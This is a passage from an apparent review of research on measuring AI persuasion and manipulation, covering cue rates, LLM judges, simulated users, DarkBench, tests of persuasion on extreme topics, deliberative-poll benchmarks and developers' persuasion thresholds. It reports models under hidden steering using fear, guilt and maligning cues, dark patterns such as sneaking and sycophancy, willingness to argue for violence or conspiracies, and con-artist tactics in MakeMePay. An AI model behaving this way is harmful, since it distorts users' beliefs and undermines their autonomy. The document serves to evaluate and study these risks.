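The researchers also found differences between countries for every outcome and subject. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the health and policy studies, people in India strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act. However, these comparisons pool everyone in each country, including those who only read cards, so they don't show whether the chatbot's advantage over the cards was larger or smaller in India. The policies,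 funds and sums of money also varied by country. The researchers advise testing a model wherever people will use it, which is still sensible because these results give no reason to think that a British result would hold in India.

### Manipulative cues and success

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every chatbot reply in the public policy studies for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common.

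These rates are per reply, so people are more likely to encounter a cue over a whole conversation. If cues were spread randomly, a five-reply conversation would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.912⁵) of containing at least one at the lower rate and an 84% chance at the higher rate. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would reduce both figures. Even the 8.8% rate comes from a model with a hidden goal, so it does not describe everyday use.

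Explicit steering made cues more than three times as common, but it was not clearly more persuasive. On public policy, the odds ratios for changing sides were 2.10 and 1.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of cues doesn't consistently predict success.

That conclusion holds in a modest form. The two kinds of steering did not differ significantly in nine of the table's twelve comparisons. Explicit steering did better in the other three, all in finance or health, and its odds ratio was not lower in any of the twelve. Explicit steering may therefore help somewhat, but the cues may not be the reason, since only the non-explicitly steered model had been told to avoid deception.

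One reason for the weak link is that the researchers' measure of "persuasive efficacy" includes honest persuasion, as they point out. Someone who changes sides because the chatbot explained a policy well counts the same as someone it frightened into it. Under non-explicit steering, 91% of replies contained none of the eight cues, yet the model still persuaded more people than the cards did. Most of its influence probably came from something the researchers did not count. This could have been good explanation, or it could have been cherry-picking, which is not one of the eight cues.

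Belief change was less common in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more common in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. This doesn't show that appeals to fear backfire, because a model may appeal to fear when a person is already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the appeal and the lack of belief change.

A smaller study found a much closer link between manipulation and its effects. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks with manipulative or neutral AI replies. A "vulnerability index" from 0 to 1 averaged 0.58 when replies claimed authority and 0.22 when they were neutral, and it rose with the strength of the manipulation. But the index combines compliance and trust with emotional reaction, so an upsetting message could raise it without changing anyone's decision.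 The paper also gives two different values, 0.71 and 0.90, for the correlation between manipulation strength and the index. These problems and the small sample make the study too weak to overturn a result from 10,101 people.

### Language models as judges

Human experts could not read every reply in a study of this size, so researchers increasingly use language models to judge them. Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge model on examples that experts had labelled as clearly manipulative or clearly not, and it was right 94.8% of the time. On harder examples, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. These were all replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and none were obviously non-manipulative, so the judge should do better on a normal mix of replies.

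Human raters also had trouble with these examples. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the AI judge, and −0.05 between experts and laypeople. Both values are close to chance, though the researchers see the comparison as favouring the judge. The low agreement suggests that people have not settled what counts as manipulation in borderline cases, a problem that a better judge can't fix.

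A fixed judge is still useful for comparisons. If a company runs the same judge on two versions of a model and the cue rate doubles, the model's behaviour has probably changed, even if critics would put both rates higher or lower.

### Simulated users

Developers can also replace the participant with a language model, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. When Akbulut and colleagues did this, the cue rate rose from 30.3% to 64.5% under explicit steering and from 8.8% to 22.3% under non-explicit steering. When the model being tested was told only to help the simulated user decide, the rate was 1.9%, so the judge rarely flags ordinary replies.

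The researchers think the rates rose because simulated people behave differently from real ones. They wrote four characters for the simulated user and told two of them to resist or challenge the chatbot. Someone who keeps objecting gives a chatbot more chances to try guilt or fear, whereas a paid participant may just agree and move on. The researchers could also prompt the chatbot more aggressively because no real person would read its replies. The two kinds of steering ranked in the same order with simulated users as with real people, but the simulated rates would have overestimated how often real people encounter manipulation by a factor of more than two.

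They are even less reliable for measuring success. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user seeking advice on a purchase. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies and for how well the user resisted. The more manipulative the model, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89.

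The Google DeepMind experiment with real people found no relationship that strong. One likely reason for the difference is that a judge who sees heavy manipulation may also interpret the user's replies as giving in. The correlation also uses 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, and averaging removes most of the variation between conversations. GPT-4o may also give in because it is continuing a familiar kind of story in which the manipulator's victim usually gives in.

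### Fixed prompts and games

Some tests do not measure the user's reaction. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people against their own intentions. Three language models judged the replies of 14 models, most of them from 2024.

| Dark pattern | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it ("sneaking") | 79% |
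| Fostering a sense of friendship to keep the user ("user retention") | 77% |
| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such behavior, so these rates do not show how often ordinary replies are manipulative. Some categories also fit the definition of manipulation poorly. A model that writes harmful content on request may be doing what the user wants, and a weak model may distort a summary by mistake. The judges' ratings may also be skewed, since Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards their maker than the other two judges did.

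A single score, such as DarkBench's average, is based on the assumption that some models are generally more manipulative than others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested that assumption with six models in 13,590 scenarios. In one task, a model sold products with known defects to a scripted buyer who asked five factual questions. In another, it bargained over tokens and could lie about how much it valued them. The researchers scored the answers against facts they had set in advance, so they did not need an AI judge.

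They then ranked the models by how manipulative each was on five tasks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, and the most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. With only six models, any one correlation could be far from zero by chance, but an average this low over ten pairs of tasks is evidence against a strong general tendency to manipulate. The causes of manipulation also varied by task, with sales manipulation depending mainly on how bad the product was and bargaining manipulation on the penalty for lying. A developer who tested only one task could easily misjudge which model is safer.

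### Attempts to persuade on harmful topics

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether a model will try to persuade someone of something terrible. It uses 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. The researchers instruct a model to argue for a statement to a simulated user who disagrees with it. Another language model then labels each message as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.

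In the original tests, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most harmful statements. When the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training apparently covered requests for help with a crime but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one.

The labels are fairly dependable. They matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, though only 77% on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o's attempt rate varied between 56% and 74% when the labelling model and the simulated user were replaced, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the conclusion holds. However, the labelling model could not grade the strength of an attempt. On a 100-point scale, it gave the correct score only 2% of the time and tended to choose 85 regardless of the message. Kowal and colleagues therefore report only whether a model made an attempt.

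The results had changed by February 2026. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from about 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller open models may also comply readily with less extreme requests. In a partial reproduction in early 2026, Begmuratov found that four of them argued for 85% to 100% of the conspiracy theories tested.

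Gemini 3 Pro's rate depended on the prompt and on how much the model reasoned before answering. It fell to 75% when the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the task as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot. The GPT and Claude models stayed near zero at either level of reasoning. Rates for earlier Gemini versions also rose and fell from one release to the next.

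These tests measure willingness to follow a harmful instruction, so they reveal little about whether a model would manipulate someone without being asked. They also count a calm argument for a terrible act as an "attempt", though it need not be manipulative in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people of nearly every extreme statement in FAR.AI's test, but used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its replies when it had a policy to promote. These results don't conflict, because FAR.AI's test counts any attempt to persuade, whether or not the model uses manipulative tactics.

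The test also can't show whether anyone would be convinced. Kowal and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically try to recruit real people into terrorism to find out. They argue that such attempts could work, since chatbots have changed people's minds about vaccines, elections and conspiracy theories. But changing someone's opinion on a policy is very different from getting them to commit a crime, and the success rate could be close to zero.

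## Separating impact from quality

A developer who sees a large effect in a persuasion trial might reason as follows:

1. The model's output moved people strongly.
2. Output that moves people strongly has power over them.
3. A model with power over people is dangerous.
4. Therefore, this model is dangerous.

AI-generated content can change a belief a great deal without being unusually persuasive. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his new painkiller is unsafe with his blood-pressure tablets, and his belief that he can take both falls from 90 to 5 on a 100-point scale. No large persuasion trial has found an average effect anywhere near 85 points. But the man changed his mind because of the fact itself, and the leaflet in the painkiller's box would have had the same effect.

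A model with high-quality output can still be unsafe, because some kinds of quality can help a false claim as well as a true one. A skilled barrister can win an acquittal for a guilty client, and Claude led quiz takers to wrong answers more often than paid human persuaders did. Output can be good because it is true, because it contains many relevant facts, or because it is clear and well organised. Nobody can use the truth of a claim to argue for its opposite, but clear writing and a large supply of plausible facts, whether selected or invented, can support either side. A developer therefore needs to know what produced the effect, and whether it would persist if the model had to defend a false conclusion.

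### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether emotional language makes a message more persuasive. They write four versions of an appeal for a new flood barrier. Each is either plain or emotional, and either thin (two facts) or dense (twelve facts). They assign readers to the versions at random and get these results, which are invented:

| Persuasive effect (pp, invented) | Thin | Dense |
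|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 10 |
| Emotional | 5 | 12 |

With all four versions, the researchers can see that emotion adds 2 points at either level of density (5 − 3 and 12 − 10), while density adds 7. If they had tested only the plain, thin message and the emotional, dense one, they would have found a difference of 9 points and might have credited all of it to emotion.

In this example the two components simply add up, but they could also interact. If the emotional, dense message had scored 16, emotion would add 2 points to a thin message and 6 to a dense one, and there would be no single answer to how much emotion adds. Interactions are also harder to detect. If each version has n readers and the unexplained spread in their answers is s, then

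standard error of emotion's average effect = s ÷ √n

standard error of the interaction = 2s ÷ √n

The average effect is the mean of two differences, and averaging cancels some of their noise, but the interaction is one difference minus the other, so it carries the noise of both. With 1,000 readers per version and a standard deviation of 14 points, about what first ratings left unexplained in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error is 0.44 points for the average effect and 0.89 for the interaction. Emotion's 2-point effect would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.9, but the researchers could easily miss an interaction of 1.5 points.

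Changing only the emotion in a message is difficult. If the emotional version describes a family stranded on a roof, readers also learn the fact that floods strand families. Researchers can start from a fixed list of facts and ask people who don't know the study's purpose to count the facts each version conveys. Length is also hard to control, because padding a message that has few facts to match the length of one that has many makes it duller. Researchers have even less control in live conversation. For example, when Hackenburg and colleagues limited models to human speed and message length, the models also made fewer factual claims.

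### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made an influential early case for benign persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general to address what a particular believer found convincing. Popular explanations held that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, such as the need to feel certain, secure or unique, in which case evidence should do little to change their minds.

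"Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" reports experiments in which 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

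The model was persuasive, and people were better informed after talking to it. But in every persuasive conversation it argued for the side with the better evidence, so the experiment couldn't show how much of the effect depended on the model being right.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), from later research led by Costello, separated impact from quality by having a model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. The true side was not consistently more persuasive. This supports the comparison with the barrister, since the same abilities apparently let a model talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one.

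When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. In the British policy trials, however, false claims did not make conversations more persuasive than true ones. The results probably differ because someone arguing for or against a wealth tax can find plenty of accurate material, while someone arguing that the moon landings were faked soon runs out. An accuracy rule would therefore limit the moon-landing argument far more. But a company that wanted to deceive people would not impose such a rule, and a model that follows it can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention.

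### Removing one component at a time

Researchers can also remove one element of a persuasive conversation and measure how much of the effect disappears. When Lin's team stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence in experiments on the Canadian and Polish elections, the chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The chatbots' factual claims were not always accurate, and in all three countries the team studied, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

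Something other than facts must have produced the remaining effect, possibly politeness. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that politeness and evidence were among the most frequent strategies in the American experiment. However, the researchers had asked the models to make a respectful case based on argument, and the frequency of these strategies does not show that they were effective.

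A chatbot that is barred from citing evidence has less to say, and it may sound evasive when someone asks how it knows something. Some of the lost persuasion could come from this evasiveness rather than from the missing facts.

The losses from removing different features also don't have to add up to the whole effect. Suppose a conversation with good facts and clear explanations moves people by 10 points, and removing either one leaves only 4, because few people are convinced by muddled facts or by clear explanations without good facts. Each removal reduces the effect by 6 points, so a researcher could report that facts account for 60% of the effect and clarity for another 60%. Even if chatbots lose more than half their power to persuade without facts, everything else could still contribute half or more.

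Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two kinds of tailoring. Before the 2024 American election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. An AI model fact-checked each person's own claim, with arguments tailored either to the information the person lacked or to the person's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated dialogue or a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. The simple statement gave the same verdict without the reasons, so it should have worked about as well if people had only been deferring to an authority.

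The two kinds of tailoring did not differ significantly. Both versions contained a fact-check, so this result doesn't show that facts are unnecessary. It suggests only that appealing to values worked little better than a more informational approach, though the sample may have been too small to detect a small difference.

Trust in machines as neutral is unlikely to be the main reason chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Researchers varied whom participants thought they were talking to, and PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that belief fell whether or not people recognised the AI as AI. When people received a sympathetic reply, its stated author did affect how understood they felt, so labels may affect comfort more than belief.

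### What mediation analysis can't prove

Many researchers measure a component, such as the number of facts in each conversation, instead of removing it. They then estimate how much of the effect occurred through it. This is mediation analysis, the *a* × *b* calculation described earlier for feelings, and it has the same weakness here.

Suppose researchers randomly give a chatbot either a basic instruction to persuade or an instruction to use facts. Half of the participants are curious people and half are not, though the researchers don't measure this. The numbers are invented:

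| Instruction and participant | Claims in the conversation | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, incurious | 5 | 4 |
| Basic, curious | 15 | 12 |
| Facts, incurious | 10 | 8 |
| Facts, curious | 20 | 16 |

On average, telling the chatbot to use facts adds 5 claims and 4 points of opinion change. Among people whose chatbots had the same instruction, each extra claim is associated with 0.8 more points of opinion change. The indirect effect is 5 × 0.8 = 4 points, so the claims seem to explain the entire benefit of the instruction.

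But the same table could arise if the claims had no effect. Curious people ask more questions, which draws more claims out of the chatbot, and they may also be readier to change their minds. That alone would produce the 8-point gap between curious and incurious participants. The instruction to use facts might also make the chatbot explain things more clearly, which would produce the other 4 points. Both explanations fit the whole table, so a larger sample would not show which is right. Limiting the number of claims would make the model less persuasive only if the claims themselves, rather than the clarity of its explanations, change people's minds.

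Researchers could measure curiosity and adjust for it, but another trait might bias the result in the same way. They can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to affect both the number of claims and people's opinions to erase the result. Assigning the number of claims at random would be better, perhaps by giving each conversation a quota. A quota is still imperfect, because a chatbot that has to make 20 claims has less room to explain each one.

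### Correcting votes for style

Sites that rank AI models by pairwise votes have a similar problem. Voters tend to prefer long, neatly formatted replies, so a model can climb the ranking without giving better answers. Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known of these sites, introduced a correction called style control in August 2024. It works by adding style to the formula that turns votes into ratings:

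chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating gap + style gap) ÷ 400))

The rating gap is A's rating minus B's. The style gap is the number of points A's reply gains by being longer or by having more headings, bold text and lists. Both are estimated together from all the votes. They can be separated because each model's replies vary in length and format. If a model wins mainly when its reply is longer, much of its success is attributed to length.

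For example, suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, a combined gap of 100 points. If A's longer replies account for 60 of those points, the rating gap is 40, and A would win only about 56% of the votes if both models wrote in the same style. When the site first applied its correction, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Style control is a statistical adjustment rather than an experiment, so it has some of the same weaknesses as mediation analysis. If one reply is longer because it covers an important exception that the other missed, the correction penalises the model for being thorough. The style features don't include flattery, so a model that wins votes by praising people keeps the benefit. To measure the effect of formatting itself, researchers would have to show voters the same answer in two formats.

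### Whether people end up with truer beliefs

When a question has a right answer, researchers can ignore how a model persuades and check whether people end up closer to the truth. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested a worst case by choosing difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people could either answer these questions or decline to. Because the advice was wrong, any influence it had could not come from being right.

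People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know, whether they had asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. They answered more questions than people without it but were correct about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants sought and followed the advice less and did better. They still said they didn't know far less often than people without the AI.

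The assistant's answers had a strong effect even though they were wrong, but this doesn't mean the participants were foolish. Following an assistant that is right nine times in ten in ordinary life is usually sensible, and the experiment included only cases where the assistant was wrong. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer has little reason to check it.

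Chatbots look better in experiments that let them give accurate information. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes one about American crime rates and vaccine safety. The researchers randomly assigned people to explore these subjects with ChatGPT, search the internet or do neither. Both ChatGPT and internet search left people with more accurate beliefs than doing neither, and the researchers couldn't distinguish their effects. A British study found the same pattern with more subjects and newer models.

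In studies that compared chatbots with material written by experts, such as the World Health Organization's, the chatbots sometimes left people with beliefs that were at least as accurate and sometimes with less accurate ones. In another experiment, ChatGPT's fact-checks were less effective than ones designed by researchers at helping people tell true headlines from false ones. Most of this work used old versions of ChatGPT, and newer models that search the web may do better.

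Tappin argues from these results that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done otherwise, so it is not a fixed property of the chatbot. The same is true of effects on feelings. In one experiment he describes, 15 minutes of talking with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as talking with an anonymous stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts reported no such reduction. A researcher who compared GPT-3 only with YouTube might have concluded that it was unusually good at comforting people, when a conversation with almost anyone might have been enough.

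This dependence on the alternative also creates a problem for regulators. The ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act covers only decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken". As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". It could mean using no AI, using a different version of the same model, or asking a friend.

Opinions differ on how reassuring it is that models persuade mainly with evidence. Stafford considers it good news for human rationality, because it means that models have no magic words and persuade people the way people persuade one another. He compares models to books, in which people have been able to write lies for thousands of years. He sees a risk in models that choose claims for their effect regardless of their truth, which he likens to the formal definition of bullshit. But he expects people would learn to distrust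 such models, which would then lose their influence.

That correction depends on people finding out that a model was wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude less after they had confidently rejected its advice, which fits Stafford's prediction. But they could confidently reject it only on questions where they already knew better. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants mostly didn't know better, and they became more confident. Listeners in political chats were also very poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims. Trust may therefore correct itself on topics where people can easily check the answer, such as tomorrow's weather, but hardly at all on topics where they can't, such as the effects of a tariff.

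### What informed people come to think

Researchers can't check opinions about policy, such as whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, against a set of correct answers, so they need another standard. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, argue that preventing all AI persuasion is neither realistic nor desirable. They propose comparing AI's influence with how opinions change when ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue.

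In the 1980s, the political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for this called deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then survey the citizens again. The change in average opinion is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to think an issue through.

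*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules and the behaviour of chatbots. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the policies with the model, which acted as a discussion partner, not as an advocate. The rest talked with it about travel.

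Participants who discussed policy talked for ten minutes on average, and about 44% said the conversation had changed their views. On an 11-point scale, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points for the general political questions and 1.30 points for the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including changes caused by careless answers, so they are larger than a persuasive effect would be.

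For each proposal, the researchers then compared the average change after AI conversations with that in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the general political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association among people who had talked about travel, and they conclude that discussing the policies produced the association. That is probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large, with about 85 people per topic, so a similar association would have been harder to detect there.

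The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points after deliberation in the original polls, but was practically unchanged (+0.03) after AI conversations. People's answers also became slightly more spread out, although the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

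The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions, but participants' ratings of them differed considerably. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 much lower on most of these qualities. People's ratings of a conversation may therefore be a poor measure of how it affected them.

There are several objections to using deliberative polls as the standard, some of which Hewitt and colleagues raise. Experts must choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The idea that good influence resembles open debate among equals comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

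A matching direction also doesn't show how the chatbot changed people's minds. It could frighten people into supporting the same energy policy that citizens had come to support by discussing it. The comparison doesn't detect excessive influence either. If deliberation moved opinion on three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points and a chatbot moved it by 1, 2 and 3, the two sets of changes would be perfectly correlated, although the chatbot had five times the effect.

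Political slant is harder to rule out. If deliberation moved people to the left on most of the chosen proposals, a chatbot that always argued for the left-wing position would score well without helping anyone think. Hewitt and colleagues found that the association also held among supporters of each party, but a slanted chatbot could push both parties' supporters the same way. A better check would include some proposals on which deliberation moved people left and some on which it moved them right, then test whether the chatbot's influence changed direction too.

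A chatbot might also depart from the polls because it has information the citizens didn't, such as the result of a trial published after they met. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend examining large differences one by one. They also advise developers not to train models to match the polls, and are especially concerned about differences that would benefit the company behind the model.

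## Which measures could serve as danger thresholds

Suppose a developer's new model moves opinions by 14 points in a trial, while the previous one moved them by 12. The developer still has to decide whether to release it. If the developer has set a dangerous-capability threshold, it has made part of that decision in advance by committing to act on a score above a stated level. Without a threshold, it chooses its limit after seeing the result, often with a launch date approaching.

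A score can do this job only if four things are true:

1. The score depends mainly on the model, not on the topic, the participants or the comparison group.
2. Models with higher scores are more likely to cause severe harm.
3. The developer can measure the score before release, precisely enough to know which side of the threshold the model is on.
4. Crossing the threshold triggers a response that reduces the harm.

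Hacking tests come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A model either breaks into a test server or doesn't, and the same server is no harder to break into next month. Persuasion tests meet them less well because people differ from one another and change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones.

### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI was the first large developer to try setting danger thresholds for persuasion. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. Each risk had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. For persuasion, a model was at medium if its output was about as persuasive as typical human writing online, such as an average news article, and at critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.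 OpenAI committed to releasing only models that were at medium or below with safeguards in place.

Researchers could test the medium level by comparing a model's writing with news articles, but they could hardly test the critical level, because they would have to talk large numbers of people into harming themselves.

One of OpenAI's three main tests drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Models wrote replies to old posts, and human raters judged how persuasive the AI and human replies were. OpenAI reported the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one, and called this a percentile. GPT-3.5 scored at the 38th percentile and o3-mini, released in January 2025, at the 82nd. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

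This percentile is a poor measure of how far ahead a model is. Suppose raters give 80 out of 100 human replies a score of 4 out of 10 and the other 20 a score of 8. A model that always scores 5 and one that always scores 7 would both beat 80% of the replies. The scale also stops at 100, so a model that narrowly beats every human reply gets the same percentile as one that is far better. And the raters judged arguments addressed to someone else, so the test didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

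In MakeMePay, one AI model plays a con artist and another plays a person with $100 to spend. GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars. Another OpenAI model succeeded less often but took more money in total. The two models would therefore rank differently under a threshold based on success rate than under one based on total dollars.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the remaining test, MakeMeSay, which xAI has adopted as its only test of harmful manipulation. One model has to get another to say a codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for Grok 4. From this poor performance at what it calls a particularly simple benchmark, xAI concludes that the model poses no significant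 risk from advanced persuasion.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be poor at steering another model towards a codeword and still be good at arguing for a minimum wage. Grok 4 also did badly at the game, but in Chen and colleagues' November trial it moved about 12 in every 100 Americans to its side of a policy question. The win rate also depends on the opponent. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games in OpenAI's tests, but it played against a different model, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

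### Why OpenAI dropped it

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Under the new version, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations.

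Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, such as the particular danger persuasion may pose to children or people in authoritarian states.

OpenAI had a reasonable case on measurement, since none of its three main tests recorded a change in a real person's opinion. But weak tests could also have been a reason to build better ones, and several research groups had already run randomised trials with thousands of people by the time of the change. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is harder to defend for this risk. Large-scale persuasion would probably be gradual, so a rule that favours sudden harms tends to exclude it however large the eventual damage.

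The sycophantic update to GPT-4o came out nine days later. Keeping the category might not have stopped it, because the persuasion tests did not measure flattery.

### Google's exploratory level

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the document that sets out its thresholds. A representative told Axios that the company had also developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

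Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is currently at version 3.1, dated April 2026. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this is reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't list the contexts or set a score for "substantially". It describes the level as exploratory and says the level may change considerably as research develops.

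Google DeepMind has also introduced a lower level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which covers harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that made fraud somewhat more common would not reach the manipulation threshold unless the total damage counted as severe.

Below the main level is an alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the reasoning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level. The gap between the two therefore has to cover both progress and measurement error:

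alert threshold = dangerous level − expected gain before the next test − margin for error

Suppose a developer decides that a persuasive effect of 30 points is dangerous, although nobody has good evidence for that figure. It expects models to gain 4 points before the next test, and its trials have a standard error of 1.5 points. To have about a 95% chance of catching a model at the limit, it allows a margin of 1.64 × 1.5, or about 2.5 points. It therefore sets the alert threshold at 30 − 4 − 2.5 = 23.5 points.

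Google still assesses its newest models for manipulation. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) devotes about 14 pages to it, with sections on threat models, the exploratory level and independent external testing.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks had no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. xAI tests for manipulation, but its system card for Grok 4.20 gives no score that would change the company's decision. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits, and in 2025 it placed most models in the yellow zone for persuasion. In the lab's experiment, which had about 9,000 participants, more capable models tended to be more persuasive (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 422*).

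### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and also places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

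The Code asks companies to define their own measurable levels of risk, normally including at least one that their model hasn't reached, and to explain why they consider the risk acceptable. It doesn't set a score itself. Leaving the choice to companies suits a field in which researchers still disagree about the right measure, but it also lets a company choose a test that its model will pass.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation for European regulators three months after removing persuasion from its own framework. The public may learn little from these assessments, because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and companies can publish summaries instead.

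### How much of the score comes from the model

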